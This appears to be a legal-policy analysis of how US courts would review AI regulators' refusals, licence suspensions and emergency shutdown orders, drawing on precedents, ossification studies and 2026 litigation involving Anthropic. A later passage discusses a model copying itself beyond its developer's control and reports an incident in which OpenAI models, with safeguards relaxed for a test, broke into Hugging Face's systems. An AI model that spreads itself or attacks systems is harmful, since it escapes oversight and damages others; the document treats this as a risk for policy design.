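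The strictness of review also varies from court to court. Most appeals courts had upheld the FDA's refusals, but the full Fifth Circuit had struck them down. In a companion case, the Supreme Court allowed retailers to challenge refusals as well, so a manufacturer can now bring its case in the Fifth Circuit by suing jointly with a Texas retailer. An AI statute that let cloud companies challenge a regulator's refusal to approve a model they planned to resell would allow the same tactic, unless it required all challenges to go to one court.

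*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) went furthest towards deference. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah, after a study of its environmental effects that was more than 3,600 pages long. The D.C. Circuit overturned the approval because it found that the study had not adequately examined the extra drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, told courts not to "micromanage" agencies' choices about what such studies cover if those choices fall "within a broad zone of reasonableness". Construction had still not begun by then, more than three years after the approval.

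Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, objects that the majority blamed litigation for delaying projects without citing any empirical support. He also expects agencies to divide large projects into small ones so that no single study reveals the full effect. An AI regulator could do the same by approving a series of minor updates, none of which looked dangerous alone. It is uncertain how much the decision would help an AI regulator, because the environmental statute only requires agencies to write a report. The Court called it "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (quoted in Rieders Travis, *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*, 2025). A licensing statute would set conditions for refusing a model, and a court would have to check that the agency had met them.

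The three decisions conflict less than their tone suggests. The railway board and the FDA had considered the evidence and drawn debatable conclusions from it, while the EPA had left a question unanswered. Critics of the Ohio decision would say the question hardly mattered, and they may be right. Still, a regulator can protect itself by adding a few paragraphs that answer such questions.

### Refusing to approve a model

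Suppose a law like the MONITOR Act lets an agency refuse to approve a model that would pose an unreasonable risk to public safety. The agency's laboratory has the model attempt 40 simulated attacks on computer networks. The model completes 22, or 55 per cent, which is above the agency's limit of 50 per cent, so the agency refuses approval.

The burden of proof may decide the case. The tobacco statute required the FDA to refuse any product whose maker had not shown that selling it would be appropriate for public health, so the agency only had to explain why the makers' evidence fell short. If an AI statute required developers to show that their models were safe, a refusal would be much easier to defend than if the agency had to prove the danger itself. Under either rule, the agency could rely on the developer's test results instead of running its own experiments, because the Supreme Court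 held in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021) that the APA imposes no general duty to commission studies.

**Test validity.** The agency would have to explain in the record why success in the simulation predicts success against real networks, which have defenders who notice intruders. It would also have to identify the version of the model, the tools it had, the number of attempts and whether its safeguards were switched on. A developer might object that the tasks had leaked into the training data, or that better prompting would have changed the score. If the agency had answered the objection, a court would normally defer to it. But if the laboratory had removed the safeguards and the agency treated the results as those of the released product, a court would probably set aside the refusal because the agency's explanation contradicted the evidence. The agency could avoid this by finding,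 with supporting evidence, that users would soon defeat the safeguards.

Some statutes set stricter requirements for regulators. The car-safety law required standards to be "objective", and in 1972 a federal appeals court sent back part of an earlier airbag rule because its specifications for the crash-test dummy, including neck flexibility, were too loose to give repeatable results. If Congress put the same word in an AI statute, a court could reject a test solely because it gave different scores in different laboratories.

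Forty tasks are a small sample. If they are a random selection of the attacks that matter, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 40 to 69 per cent, so the true rate could easily be below the limit. That wouldn't by itself make the decision unlawful, because no rule of administrative law requires statistical significance and *Baltimore Gas* lets an agency err on the side of caution. The agency would have to disclose the interval and explain why it resolved the doubt against release, perhaps because nobody could undo a successful attack on a hospital. If it reported 55 per cent as exact, it would invite the criticism that NHTSA received.

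The agency would need to give a reason for setting the threshold at 50 per cent and connect the score to harm. It would not have to prove that 50 is better than 45, since any line is somewhat arbitrary. In the *Benzene* case of 1980, the leading opinion held that the workplace-safety agency must find a significant risk before tightening a limit. It contrasted a one-in-a-billion chance of death with one in a thousand, and left the cases in between largely to the agency. An AI regulator may have no such probability, only a score and an argument about what attackers could do with the model. That could be enough under a statute that refers to "unreasonable risk", but the score alone would not be.

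A court would be more likely to object if the agency had changed its limit. If the agency had published a limit of 70 per cent and the developer had designed its safeguards to meet that figure, a refusal at 55 per cent would very likely be arbitrary unless the agency acknowledged the change. If the agency had said only that it would look at "the totality of the evidence", *White Lion* suggests that the developer would have nothing to rely on. The decision therefore gives regulators a reason to keep their guidance vague.

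**Alternatives.** The agency could have approved the model for vetted customers only, or required the developer to watch for misuse. A court wouldn't expect it to discuss every conceivable measure. But if it had approved earlier models on those terms, or the developer had proposed them, the agency would repeat NHTSA's mistake about airbags by not discussing them. A single paragraph could be enough, such as one explaining that a stolen password would give an attacker the same access as a vetted customer.

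Even a complete record doesn't protect a decision if the stated reason is not the real one. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected a contrived reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, and in 2026 a federal judge in California found pretext when Anthropic challenged the government's actions against it.

### The ossification thesis

Writing a record like that takes time, and many scholars believe that fear of reversal has made federal rulemaking slow and rigid. They call this ossification, a term Donald Elliott coined at a Duke Law School conference in 1990. Thomas McGarity made the fullest case for this view in 1992, arguing that agencies facing unpredictable judges commission more studies and write longer justifications than a problem deserves. He said they also hesitate to reopen a rule that has survived in court, even if it is out of date, or avoid rules altogether and make policy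 through guidance and individual cases. McGarity also blamed the White House and Congress for adding procedures. Shapiro and Murphy agree in *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable* (2016) that all three branches have made rulemaking steadily more burdensome over fifty years.

The best-known example is NHTSA. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst found in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that the agency largely gave up writing new safety standards in the mid-1970s and turned to recalls of defective cars. Courts had demanded detailed proof for its standards but readily upheld recalls. Mashaw and Harfst thought the public was worse off as a result, because recalls repair faulty parts in cars already on the road but seldom make the next design safer.

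The passive-restraint rule fits their account well. NHTSA and its parent department issued about 60 notices on it before the Supreme Court ruled. According to a Justice Department brief, the final version appeared in 1984 after nearly 15 years of analysis, rulemaking and litigation. But the courts caused only part of that delay. In 1974 Congress banned a device that stopped cars from starting until the driver buckled up, because voters hated it, and the same law strengthened the recall programme. Successive Transportation Secretaries suspended, revived and cancelled the rule as administrations changed. By the time *State Farm* reached the Court, judges were forcing a reluctant agency to keep a safety rule.

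### What the measurements show

One agency's history can't separate these causes. Cary Coglianese's *In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) argues that general claims about what slows rulemaking need comparisons across many rules.

Jason and Susan Yackee have done most of that work.

 

*Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) covered every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006. It found that agencies issued many rules, fairly quickly, and that procedural constraints might speed rules up at first. This effect weakened or reversed for proposals that had been pending a long time.

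That period began after ossification had supposedly set in, so it offered no earlier baseline. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) therefore collected every rule that the Interior Department proposed or issued through public comment from 1950 to 1990, and compared the years up to 1975 with the years after. If the thesis were right, the department should have issued fewer rules after 1975, taken longer over them and abandoned more proposals. The paper judged the evidence for a serious or widespread problem to be mixed and relatively weak. In the later period, agencies could still issue historically large numbers of rules relatively quickly.

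Pierce's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) criticised the choice of department, the dividing date and the standard for calling a rule slow. The figures warrant caution because a count gives a minor rule the same weight as one that transforms an industry, and lawsuits concentrate on the second kind. Measuring from proposal to final rule also misses the years of preparation beforehand, when an agency that fears the courts would do most of its work to guard against lawsuits. Any dataset of rules also leaves out those an agency never attempted.

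Pierce's own measure is weaker. *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, a shorter version of his argument from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, proposes relying on the many experts on particular agencies who consider ossification a serious problem. But the Yackees were trying to test whether those experts are right.

There is less evidence on the courts in particular. Jordan's *Ossification Revisited* (2000) looked at what happened after judges sent rules back to agencies. According to Coglianese's review in Jotwell, it examined 71 cases and found that judicial review did not significantly impede agencies in pursuing their policy goals. This suggests that agencies can usually recover from losing in court, but it doesn't show how many never attempted a rule because they feared review. A 1992 study of 150 EPA rules found almost no link between White House review and the time a rule took, but it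 did not measure the effect of courts.

In the most recent study, *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, Yackee and Yackee (2024) surveyed 1,460 agency leaders across all 50 states. The leaders reported issuing numerous rules, apparently quickly, and the study concludes that fears about procedural oversight may be exaggerated. However, the data are self-reported, and few state rules attract the kind of litigation that a federal limit on frontier models would.

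Together, the studies make it unlikely that judicial review has paralysed rulemaking in general. They do not settle whether it delays the few rules that are costly, technical and bitterly contested, as a rule on frontier models would be.

### Would AI rules be out of date before review ends?

A delay that hardly matters for car safety could matter a great deal for AI. If an agency took a year to write a rule and a court took another year to review it, the judges would be examining tests designed for models several generations old. The ossification studies measured how long rulemaking takes, but none measured how long the rules stay useful.

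However, a lawsuit does not normally suspend a rule or stop the agency from updating it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued its first waste table in 1974, an interim version in 1977 and a final one in 1979, all while litigation continued. In 1983 the Supreme Court reviewed only the final version. The greater danger, which McGarity described, is that an agency that has just won a case about its tests will be reluctant to replace them.

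The government's use of private requests and export-control letters in 2026 resembles NHTSA's turn to recalls, but fear of judicial review of AI rules explains at most part of it. No court had struck down a federal safety rule for frontier models, and officials had no licensing statute under which to write one. The ossification studies also deal mainly with rules. When an agency issues an order against one model, it can respond to one developer's objections far faster than it could to thousands of public comments on a rule.

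### Ways to keep up

An agency could put lasting duties in a rule and the details in guidance. The rule might require developers to test for dangerous hacking ability by sound and current methods, and the guidance would name the methods. The agency could then replace an outdated test in weeks. But guidance can't bind anyone. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the D.C. Circuit threw out guidance on emissions monitoring because the EPA was treating it as compulsory without first taking public comment. An AI regulator would therefore have to accept other equally effective methods and justify each refusal on the facts of the case.

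An agency that issues an interim final rule puts it into effect first and takes comments afterwards. The APA allows this if the agency has "good cause" to find that prior comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that agencies issued about 35 per cent of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without first publishing a proposal, so they skip this step more often than the debate implies. Courts do check whether the agency had good cause. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit struck down an interim rule that let a truck-engine maker pay penalties and go on selling engines that broke emission limits. But in 2022 the Supreme Court accepted the approach of winter as good cause for a rule requiring health workers to be vaccinated against Covid. A newly discovered way to make a model attack power grids would be a strong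 case for good cause, but the general speed of AI progress would be a weak one, because it would excuse the agency from ever asking for comments first.

Sunset clauses, which make a rule expire on a set date, deal with outdated rules but weaken the protection that *State Farm* provides. In that case, NHTSA had to justify cancelling its rule, and insurers could challenge its reasons in court. With a sunset clause, the agency could have ended the rule by doing nothing, and courts rarely review inaction. A better clause would require the agency to publish a reasoned decision to renew, change or drop the rule before the expiry date, and would keep the rule in force until the agency published that decision.

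Gersen and Vermeule go further in *Thin Rationality Review*, arguing that courts should demand much less of agencies in every case. They think an agency facing real uncertainty can sometimes have good reason to act even if it can't show that its choice is the best one. Many AI decisions fit that description, but such lenient review in every case would also protect an official who had ignored the repair or the patients in the invented suspension case.

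Lighter review makes more sense for temporary measures. Justice O'Connor gave weight to the limited purpose of the waste assumption, and a short suspension is also limited. The D.C. Circuit said in 1984 that courts owe substantial deference to an agency that preserves the status quo while it works on a permanent rule. Holding back an unreleased model preserves the status quo more clearly than switching off one that hospitals already use.

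Even for a first order, a court should require the regulator to state its reason and answer the developer's main objection, which officials can do in a day. The court could accept preliminary tests and wide margins of error at first, then ask for stronger evidence each time the regulator renews the order. By the third renewal of a 90-day order, the regulator has had nine months to run better tests, and a court could fairly expect the results.

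## Can a model be shut down before any hearing?

The US government can shut down a model before hearing from its developer if officials face a genuine emergency and give the developer a prompt hearing afterwards. Otherwise, the Fifth Amendment normally entitles the developer to notice and a chance to respond first. Lawyers use the term "summary action" for a measure that takes effect before the affected party has had a hearing, and "post-deprivation hearing" for the hearing that follows. Regulators elsewhere also take summary action. In 2023, Italy's data-protection authority restricted ChatGPT before hearing from OpenAI.

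### When the hearing can wait

Courts decide what procedure the Constitution requires by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge received disability benefits until officials concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that he had recovered. He could have a full hearing only after the payments stopped, and a final decision typically took more than a year. The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

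- the importance of the private interest that the government is taking away;
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost and delay of a fuller procedure.

The Court ruled against Eldridge. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so the Court assumed that most recipients could manage for a while without them. The decision to end benefits also rested mainly on medical evidence, which doctors could give in writing. Justice Brennan replied in dissent that Eldridge had lost his home and that he and his family were sleeping in one bed.

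In an emergency, the third factor can outweigh the other two. In 1906 Chicago health inspectors told a warehouse to hand over 47 barrels of poultry they considered rotten. The warehouse refused, and the city blocked its deliveries. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court held that officials could seize and destroy bad food without a hearing, because people might eat it. The company objected that the poultry could have stayed safely in cold storage until a hearing, but the Court left that choice to the city's lawmakers. The owner could sue for damages later, and the officials would then have to prove that the food was bad. A developer can't get damages under the APA, so it depends much more on a quick hearing than the warehouse owner did.

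*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) concerned a law that required federal inspectors to stop a surface mine immediately if it endangered the public or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. A mine operator could ask the Interior Secretary for temporary relief, and the Secretary had five days to answer. A trial judge thought five days was too long and required an answer within 24 hours. The Supreme Court reversed because the law gave inspectors specific criteria and gave operators prompt review. The operators argued that inspectors had closed some mines by mistake, but the Court held that individual mistakes did not make the procedure unconstitutional.

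The Court accepted a much longer wait than five days in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988). A grand jury had indicted James Mallen, the president of a small Iowa bank, for fraud-related offences, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation suspended him without a hearing. The law gave the agency up to 30 days to hold a hearing and another 60 to issue a decision. The Court unanimously upheld this timetable, partly because an independent body, the grand jury, had already found probable cause. It warned that an unjustified delay would at some point become unconstitutional.

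In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York racing officials suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a horse failed a drug test. The Supreme Court accepted the immediate suspension but held that the state had violated due process by not assuring a prompt hearing afterward. State law set no date for the hearing and gave officials another 30 days after it to decide, so the trainer could have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it. A short order shutting down an AI model raises the same problem if it is likely to expire before the regulator has to rule on the developer's objections.

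### The phenformin suspension

Switching off a model that hospitals use is more like withdrawing a medicine than seizing spoiled poultry. Phenformin lowered blood sugar in people with diabetes, but it could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half the people who developed it. In April 1977 Public Citizen's Health Research Group asked the government to ban the drug. In July Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, declared it an "imminent hazard", the first time a Secretary had used that power against a medicine.

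The statute let Califano suspend phenformin's approval at once and hold the hearing afterwards, but he set the suspension to begin 90 days later so that doctors could move patients to other treatments. A small group of patients who still needed the drug could get it under a research exemption.

Doctors and patients sued to keep the drug on the market. In *Forsham v. Califano* (1977), a federal judge in Washington refused to block the suspension and accepted Secretary Califano's criteria for an imminent hazard. Califano had considered how severe and likely the harm would be during the ordinary withdrawal procedure, whether that procedure would probably end in withdrawal, the danger to patients of losing the drug suddenly, and whether there were other ways to protect the public. A hazard could be imminent even if it would not cause a crisis within hours. The ordinary procedure also ended in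 the drug's withdrawal, in 1978.

The case suggests that a regulator can call a risk imminent and still give users time to switch. But phenformin's harm was fairly steady, so officials could estimate roughly how many deaths each extra week would cause. They would have no such estimate for a model that might cause a single catastrophe, so the risk of a 90-day wind-down would be harder to judge.

### Suspending a licence

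If Congress required licences for AI models, the APA would give developers some further protection. Under 5 U.S.C. 558(c), before suspending or revoking a licence, an agency must tell the holder in writing which facts may justify the action and give the holder a chance to comply. The agency can skip both steps if the violation was wilful or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". An AI safety regulator could invoke the second exception in almost every case, so the protection would depend largely on whether courts asked for evidence that safety required skipping these steps.

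The APA counts almost any agency permission as a licence, including the kind of approval the MONITOR Act would require. The other two bills would not license models, so section 558(c) would not apply to their emergency orders. The U.S. House's July text of the FRONTIER Act has its own version of section 558(c)'s rule. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary of Commerce would have to give the developer notice, a hearing of some kind and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary could skip these steps only by explaining in writing why the risk was too imminent to allow them.

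The AI Kill Switch Act requires notice and a hearing before the Secretary of Homeland Security can impose a fine, but not before the Secretary can order a shutdown. The Secretary could therefore shut down a product that earns $500 million a year without first hearing from its developer.

### The same order on strong and weak evidence

In the hypothetical case, an agency suspends a model on the day it learns that the model has broken into a company's servers. The developer has a substantial interest regardless of the evidence, because it already has contracts and customers. A developer still waiting for a first approval would have a weaker claim, since it would lose only the chance of approval. The loss is less final than the destruction of food, because the developer keeps the model and can switch it on again.

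Under *Mathews*, the agency could shut the model down before a hearing if the evidence were strong. Suppose the government laboratory tested the repaired model with its normal safeguards on, and the model repeated the attack in 18 of 20 attempts. Suppose also that other customers report similar break-ins that are still going on. A mistake is then unlikely, a hearing would probably not change the decision, and the model could attack somebody else during any delay. The agency would still owe the developer a hearing soon afterwards, particularly on whether a better repair would work.

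Now suppose the break-in happened two weeks ago and nobody has reported another. The developer repaired the fault the next day, and the laboratory tested the model without its safeguards. The agency had time to send the developer a few questions, and the answers would have revealed the problem with the test. Because a hearing would have been useful and imposed little burden, skipping it probably violated due process. On similar reasoning, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had shown no urgency that could excuse listing Anthropic as a risk without notice.

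Most real cases will fall between these two, and they are harder for the developer. In *Catanzaro v. Weiden* (1999), which concerned a city's emergency demolition of buildings, the Second Circuit held that summary action is constitutional if officials had competent evidence to reasonably believe there was an emergency, even if they were wrong. A developer with a plausible answer to the evidence may therefore have to wait until the later hearing to make its case.

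The hospital probably has no due process claim. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), officials cut off federal funding for a Philadelphia nursing home, so its residents would have to move. The Supreme Court held that the residents had no right to a hearing because the decision affected them only indirectly.

### How fast review can be

The first hearing often comes after the order, so a developer needs to know how soon someone must rule on its challenge. Two existing laws set short deadlines for industries in which delay can kill people, and the two AI bills also set deadlines.

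| Order | Deadline to challenge | First ruling | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency aviation order | 48 hours | Within 5 days, by the National Transportation Safety Board | Final decision within 60 days |
| Surface-mine closure | Operator may apply for temporary relief while review is pending | Within 5 days, by the Interior Department | Order expires after 30 days unless the department holds a hearing at or near the mine |
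| AI Kill Switch Act | 48 hours | Within 5 days, by the Department of Homeland Security; silence counts as refusal | Petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order; no deadline for the court and no expiry date |
| FRONTIER Act provisional order (July text) | 10 days | Within 30 days, by the Commerce Department | Order lapses within 45 days unless a final order replaces it |

The aviation procedure most closely resembles the one proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives text of the AI Kill Switch Act. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground a pilot or an airline immediately by declaring an emergency. The pilot has 48 hours to dispute the emergency before the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA. If the Board finds there was no emergency, it suspends the order while the rest of the appeal continues.

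The AI bill has the same 48-hour and five-day limits, but the department that issued the order would also review it. The department could reject the developer's petition without giving reasons, by not answering it. The order would stay in force while the petition was pending. Defying it could cost the developer up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Rep. Lieu wants the bill passed before this Congress ends.

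The bill doesn't require a developer to ask for reconsideration before going to court. A developer that does ask would probably have to wait for the answer before filing, because the D.C. Circuit normally treats a petition for review as premature while the same party's request for reconsideration is pending. Filing in court would not suspend the order. The bill doesn't address this, and under the ordinary rules a challenger has to ask the court for a stay.

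The FRONTIER Act would give a developer a more thorough hearing but a longer wait. If the developer applied on the first day, Commerce would have to rule by day 30, and the provisional order would lapse a week after the ruling. If the developer took the full 10 days to prepare, it might wait until day 40 for a ruling. Courts could not review the provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a model could be offline for about six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. The law in *Mallen* allowed a longer wait, but only after a grand jury had indicted the banker.

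### The test for a stay

A court that can't decide the case quickly has to decide whether the order should remain in force in the meantime. The leading case is *Nken v. Holder* (2009). Jean Marc Nken, a Cameroonian seeking asylum, asked a court to postpone his deportation while it reviewed his case. The Supreme Court applied the ordinary test for a stay, rejecting the government's argument that Nken had to meet a stricter one.

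Under that test, a court first asks whether the challenger has made a strong showing that it is likely to win and whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay. These two factors matter most, and a mere possibility of success or harm is not enough. The court also considers whether a stay would substantially injure the other parties and where the public interest lies. When the government is the opposing party, the last two factors merge.

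The D.C. Circuit applied the test in April 2026, when Anthropic asked the court to suspend the company's exclusion from the Department of War's supply chain. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* reproduces most of the order. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm. Lost money does not usually count, because a court can award damages later, but Anthropic had no way to recover its losses from the government.

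The judges denied the stay anyway. They described Anthropic's side of the balance as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", and thought a stay would interfere with how the military obtained AI technology during a war. They called the legal questions novel and difficult and did not assess who was likely to win.

If courts dealt with shutdown orders in the same way, a regulator could defeat most requests for a stay by describing a serious enough danger. But the public's interest in keeping a model offline depends on whether the danger is real. In the weak version of the invented case, a judge would need to examine the laboratory's test before deciding how much weight to give it. The public interest also includes the hospital's patients, so a judge might keep the general suspension in force but let the hospital go on using the model to read scans.

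### How long the courts have taken

Challenges to restrictions on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok and to the government's measures against Anthropic show how quickly federal courts can act. The table counts days from the first filing in each case.

| Case | Interim ruling | Final judgment |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok's suit against President Trump's 2020 restrictions | 9 | None, because the government dropped its defence in 2021 |
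| TikTok's challenge to the 2024 divest-or-ban law | 220 | 213 in the D.C. Circuit, 255 in the Supreme Court |
| Anthropic in California, 2026 | 17 | 171 |
| Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, 2026 | 30 | 200 |

In 2020 the judge ruled a few hours before app stores would have had to stop offering TikTok. The 2024 case moved more slowly at first because Congress had given TikTok's owner about nine months to sell the app, so there was nothing to suspend yet. The D.C. Circuit upheld the law on 6 December. Three days later the challengers asked it to pause enforcement, in filings such as BASED Politics' *Emergency Motion for Injunction Pending Supreme Court Review* (2024), and the court refused within four days. The D.C. Circuit's order in *TikTok Inc. v. Merrick Garland* (2024) notes that the challengers wanted an injunction against an Act of Congress, which is a bigger request than a stay of a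 court's own ruling. TikTok then applied to the Supreme Court, which issued its judgment 32 days later, two days before the ban was due to start.

Anthropic filed both of its cases on 9 March 2026. The California judge blocked the government's measures on 26 March but delayed the order for a week so the government could appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The D.C. Circuit refused a stay on 8 April, heard argument on 19 May and ruled against Anthropic on 25 September. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, when the government's appeal in California was still pending.

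The interim rulings would come soon enough to matter for a 90-day order, but the final judgments would not. After 200 days, Commerce would have renewed a FRONTIER Act order twice. Even an interim ruling may come too late for a very short order. The June export order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, while the California court took 17 days to rule and the D.C. Circuit took 30.

### Making a summary power safer

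Congress could write an expiry date into the law, so that an order ends if officials do nothing. The FRONTIER Act would do this and also forbid a second provisional order on substantially the same facts. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an order would last until the Secretary lifted it. Under the mining law, an order expires unless the department holds a hearing, which gives officials a reason to hold one. Officials would need a power to renew an order in case the danger outlasts it, but renewals can become routine.

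Each side could bear the burden of proof on the questions where it has the evidence. The regulator would have to show that the model is dangerous, and the developer would have to show that its repair works. The FRONTIER Act has part of this arrangement, since Commerce would bear the burden at the hearing. Each emergency order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and any repair that could remove the risk, and Commerce would have 14 days to answer a request to lift the order.

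**Milder measures** may be enough. The AI Kill Switch Act lists several that fall short of a full shutdown:

- throttling, which means slowing the model or limiting access to it;
- disabling a particular capability;
- moving users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

In the invented case, disconnecting the model from the internet might prevent further break-ins without affecting scans. Throttling would help less, because one successful attack can be enough. The bill mentions these options only as matters for the department to consider when it writes rules on what developers must be able to do. An emergency order would have to be "proportionate", but the actions the bill names for such an order, such as ending user access, are harsher. A developer could still cite the bill's milder options in court and ask why the Secretary had passed over them.

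**Exemptions for critical users** would protect people who can't quickly replace a model. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that a sudden shutdown could disrupt customers' businesses unless they have another model ready. A hospital, for example, may need weeks to check that a substitute reads scans correctly. An exemption works well if the danger comes from malicious users, since the hospital is not one of them. It works less well if the model attacks other computers without being told to, because it could do that from the hospital's network too. In that case, the regulator could limit the exemption to scan-reading on an isolated system.

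A duty judge could review a shutdown order within days. Under federal surveillance law, the Attorney General can authorise emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent without a court order, but must apply to a judge within seven days, and the surveillance has to stop if the judge refuses. Under a similar rule for AI, the government would have to seek approval for the shutdown, rather than the developer having to seek a stay. Unlike the surveillance court, the judge could hear from the developer.

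Judges would need technical help to do this in a week. A standing panel of experts with security clearances could establish simple but decisive facts, such as which version of the model the laboratory had tested. Recruiting its members would be difficult because many people who understand frontier models work for the company under review or a rival. Fixed terms and strict conflict-of-interest rules would help.

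### Could a short stay be irreversible?

All these schemes assume that a court can correct a mistaken stay by ending it. That may be false if a model can copy itself to computers outside its developer's control, or if somebody steals its weights. If the chance of either happening were 1 in 1,000 for each day the model stayed online, a three-week stay would carry a risk of about 2 per cent, and a later ruling for the regulator would not recover the copies.

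The July incident makes the risk of a model spreading harder to dismiss. According to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), OpenAI's models combined stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had relaxed the usual safeguards for the test, and the account doesn't describe a model copying itself. But to spread, a model would have to get into other people's computers, among other things.

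The objection is strongest when the weights are still secure and the model can attack systems on its own. If the developer has already published the weights, a shutdown order can't recall them, so a stay adds much less risk. Taking a model offline also doesn't prevent theft of its weights. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the developer to preserve the weights as evidence, so a shutdown order should also require the developer to guard them.

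Reporting deadlines, like courts, can cause delay. The same bill would give developers 15 days to report an incident and the department five days to reconsider an order. The bill might not have covered the July breach, because the breach began during a test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast points out. A shorter reporting deadline would reduce the time that a dangerous model stays online without weakening the developer's right to a hearing.

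When the evidence of a possible escape is credible, a judge should refuse a general stay and decide the whole case as quickly as possible. A patient's death because the scan-reader is offline would also be irreversible, so the judge should still consider a narrow exception letting the hospital run the model on a system with no outside connection.

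## How have technology companies fared against national-security restrictions?

Since 2014, companies have won about half of their best-known court challenges to US national-security restrictions on technology and foreign investment. They have usually won because officials gave them no hearing, relied on thin evidence or exceeded their authority. Companies that mainly disputed the security threat have usually lost. Some winners soon faced the same restriction again, better justified than before.

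| Company and ruling | Power used | Main claim | Outcome | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ralls, 2014 | President's order to sell four wind-farm projects | No chance to answer the evidence | Won | Settled in 2015 and agreed to sell |
| Kaspersky, 2018 | Directive and statute removing its software from federal computers | Congress had punished it without a trial | Lost | Commerce banned sales to all US customers in 2024 |
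| Xiaomi, March 2021 | Pentagon list that closed off American investment | Listing lacked evidence | Won an injunction | Pentagon dropped the listing in May 2021 |
| Luokung, May 2021 | Same Pentagon list | Listing lacked evidence | Won an injunction | A new investment ban in June 2021 did not name it |
| Huawei, June 2021 | FCC rule against buying its equipment with federal subsidies | FCC cannot judge national security | Lost | FCC stopped approving new Huawei equipment in 2022 |
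| China Telecom, 2022 | FCC revocation of its US licence | Right to a live hearing | Lost | Revocation stayed in force |
| TikTok, January 2025 | Statute forcing its Chinese owner to sell or face a ban | Free speech | Lost | President Trump delayed enforcement; a joint venture took over the US app in January 2026 |
| DJI, 14 August 2026 | Pentagon list of "Chinese military companies" | No hearing, weak evidence, missing reasons | Mostly lost | Still listed, on grounds updated in June 2026 |
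| Hesai, 18 August 2026 | Same list as DJI | No hearing | Won | Still listed while the Pentagon reconsiders |
| Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | Bans by the President and Defense Secretary; section 3252 | Retaliation, no hearing, misread statute | Won | Pentagon exclusion under section 4713 continued |
| Anthropic, 25 September 2026 | Section 4713 exclusion | Retaliation, no hearing, misread statute | Lost 2–1 | Asked the full court to rehear the case |

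### Four companies that lost

Kaspersky is a Russian company whose antivirus software has deep access to the computers it protects. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove the software, and Congress then wrote a ban into law. Kaspersky called the law a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial. The D.C. Circuit held that Congress was protecting federal computers rather than punishing the company, and did not require proof that Russia had already used the software to spy. Kaspersky could not challenge the department's order separately, because the law would have kept its products out anyway.

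Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment, argued that a telecoms regulator had no authority to judge threats to national security. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, because the security of phone networks is part of the FCC's work and the agency had consulted the security services. The court accepted the FCC's reading of its statute under Chevron deference, which the Supreme Court has since overruled, so the ruling would be less help to an agency defending a new AI power today.

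The FCC revoked the licence of China Telecom's American subsidiary, which had held it for about two decades. The FCC let the state-owned carrier submit written evidence first, but the company wanted a live hearing with witnesses. The D.C. Circuit held that a written procedure was enough and that the FCC had adequate evidence of Chinese state control.

TikTok brought the best-known constitutional claim. The Supreme Court assumed that the law forcing its sale affected free speech, and asked whether the law served an important government interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. It upheld the law without dissent, finding that the danger that China could collect data on about 170 million American users was enough to justify it. The Court did not use the government's classified filings to reach that conclusion.

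In all four cases, either Congress itself had approved the restriction or the agency had given the company a chance to comment first. None of the courts required the government to prove that the feared harm had already happened.

### Three early wins

Ralls, a wind-farm developer owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four projects in Oregon near airspace the US Navy used for training. In 2012 President Obama ordered it to sell them. Despite the statutory bar on review, the D.C. Circuit heard the company's due process claim. The court held that Ralls had constitutionally protected property because it had already completed the purchase, so officials should have shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply before the President decided. It did not question the President's view of the danger. Ralls later received the unclassified evidence and settled.

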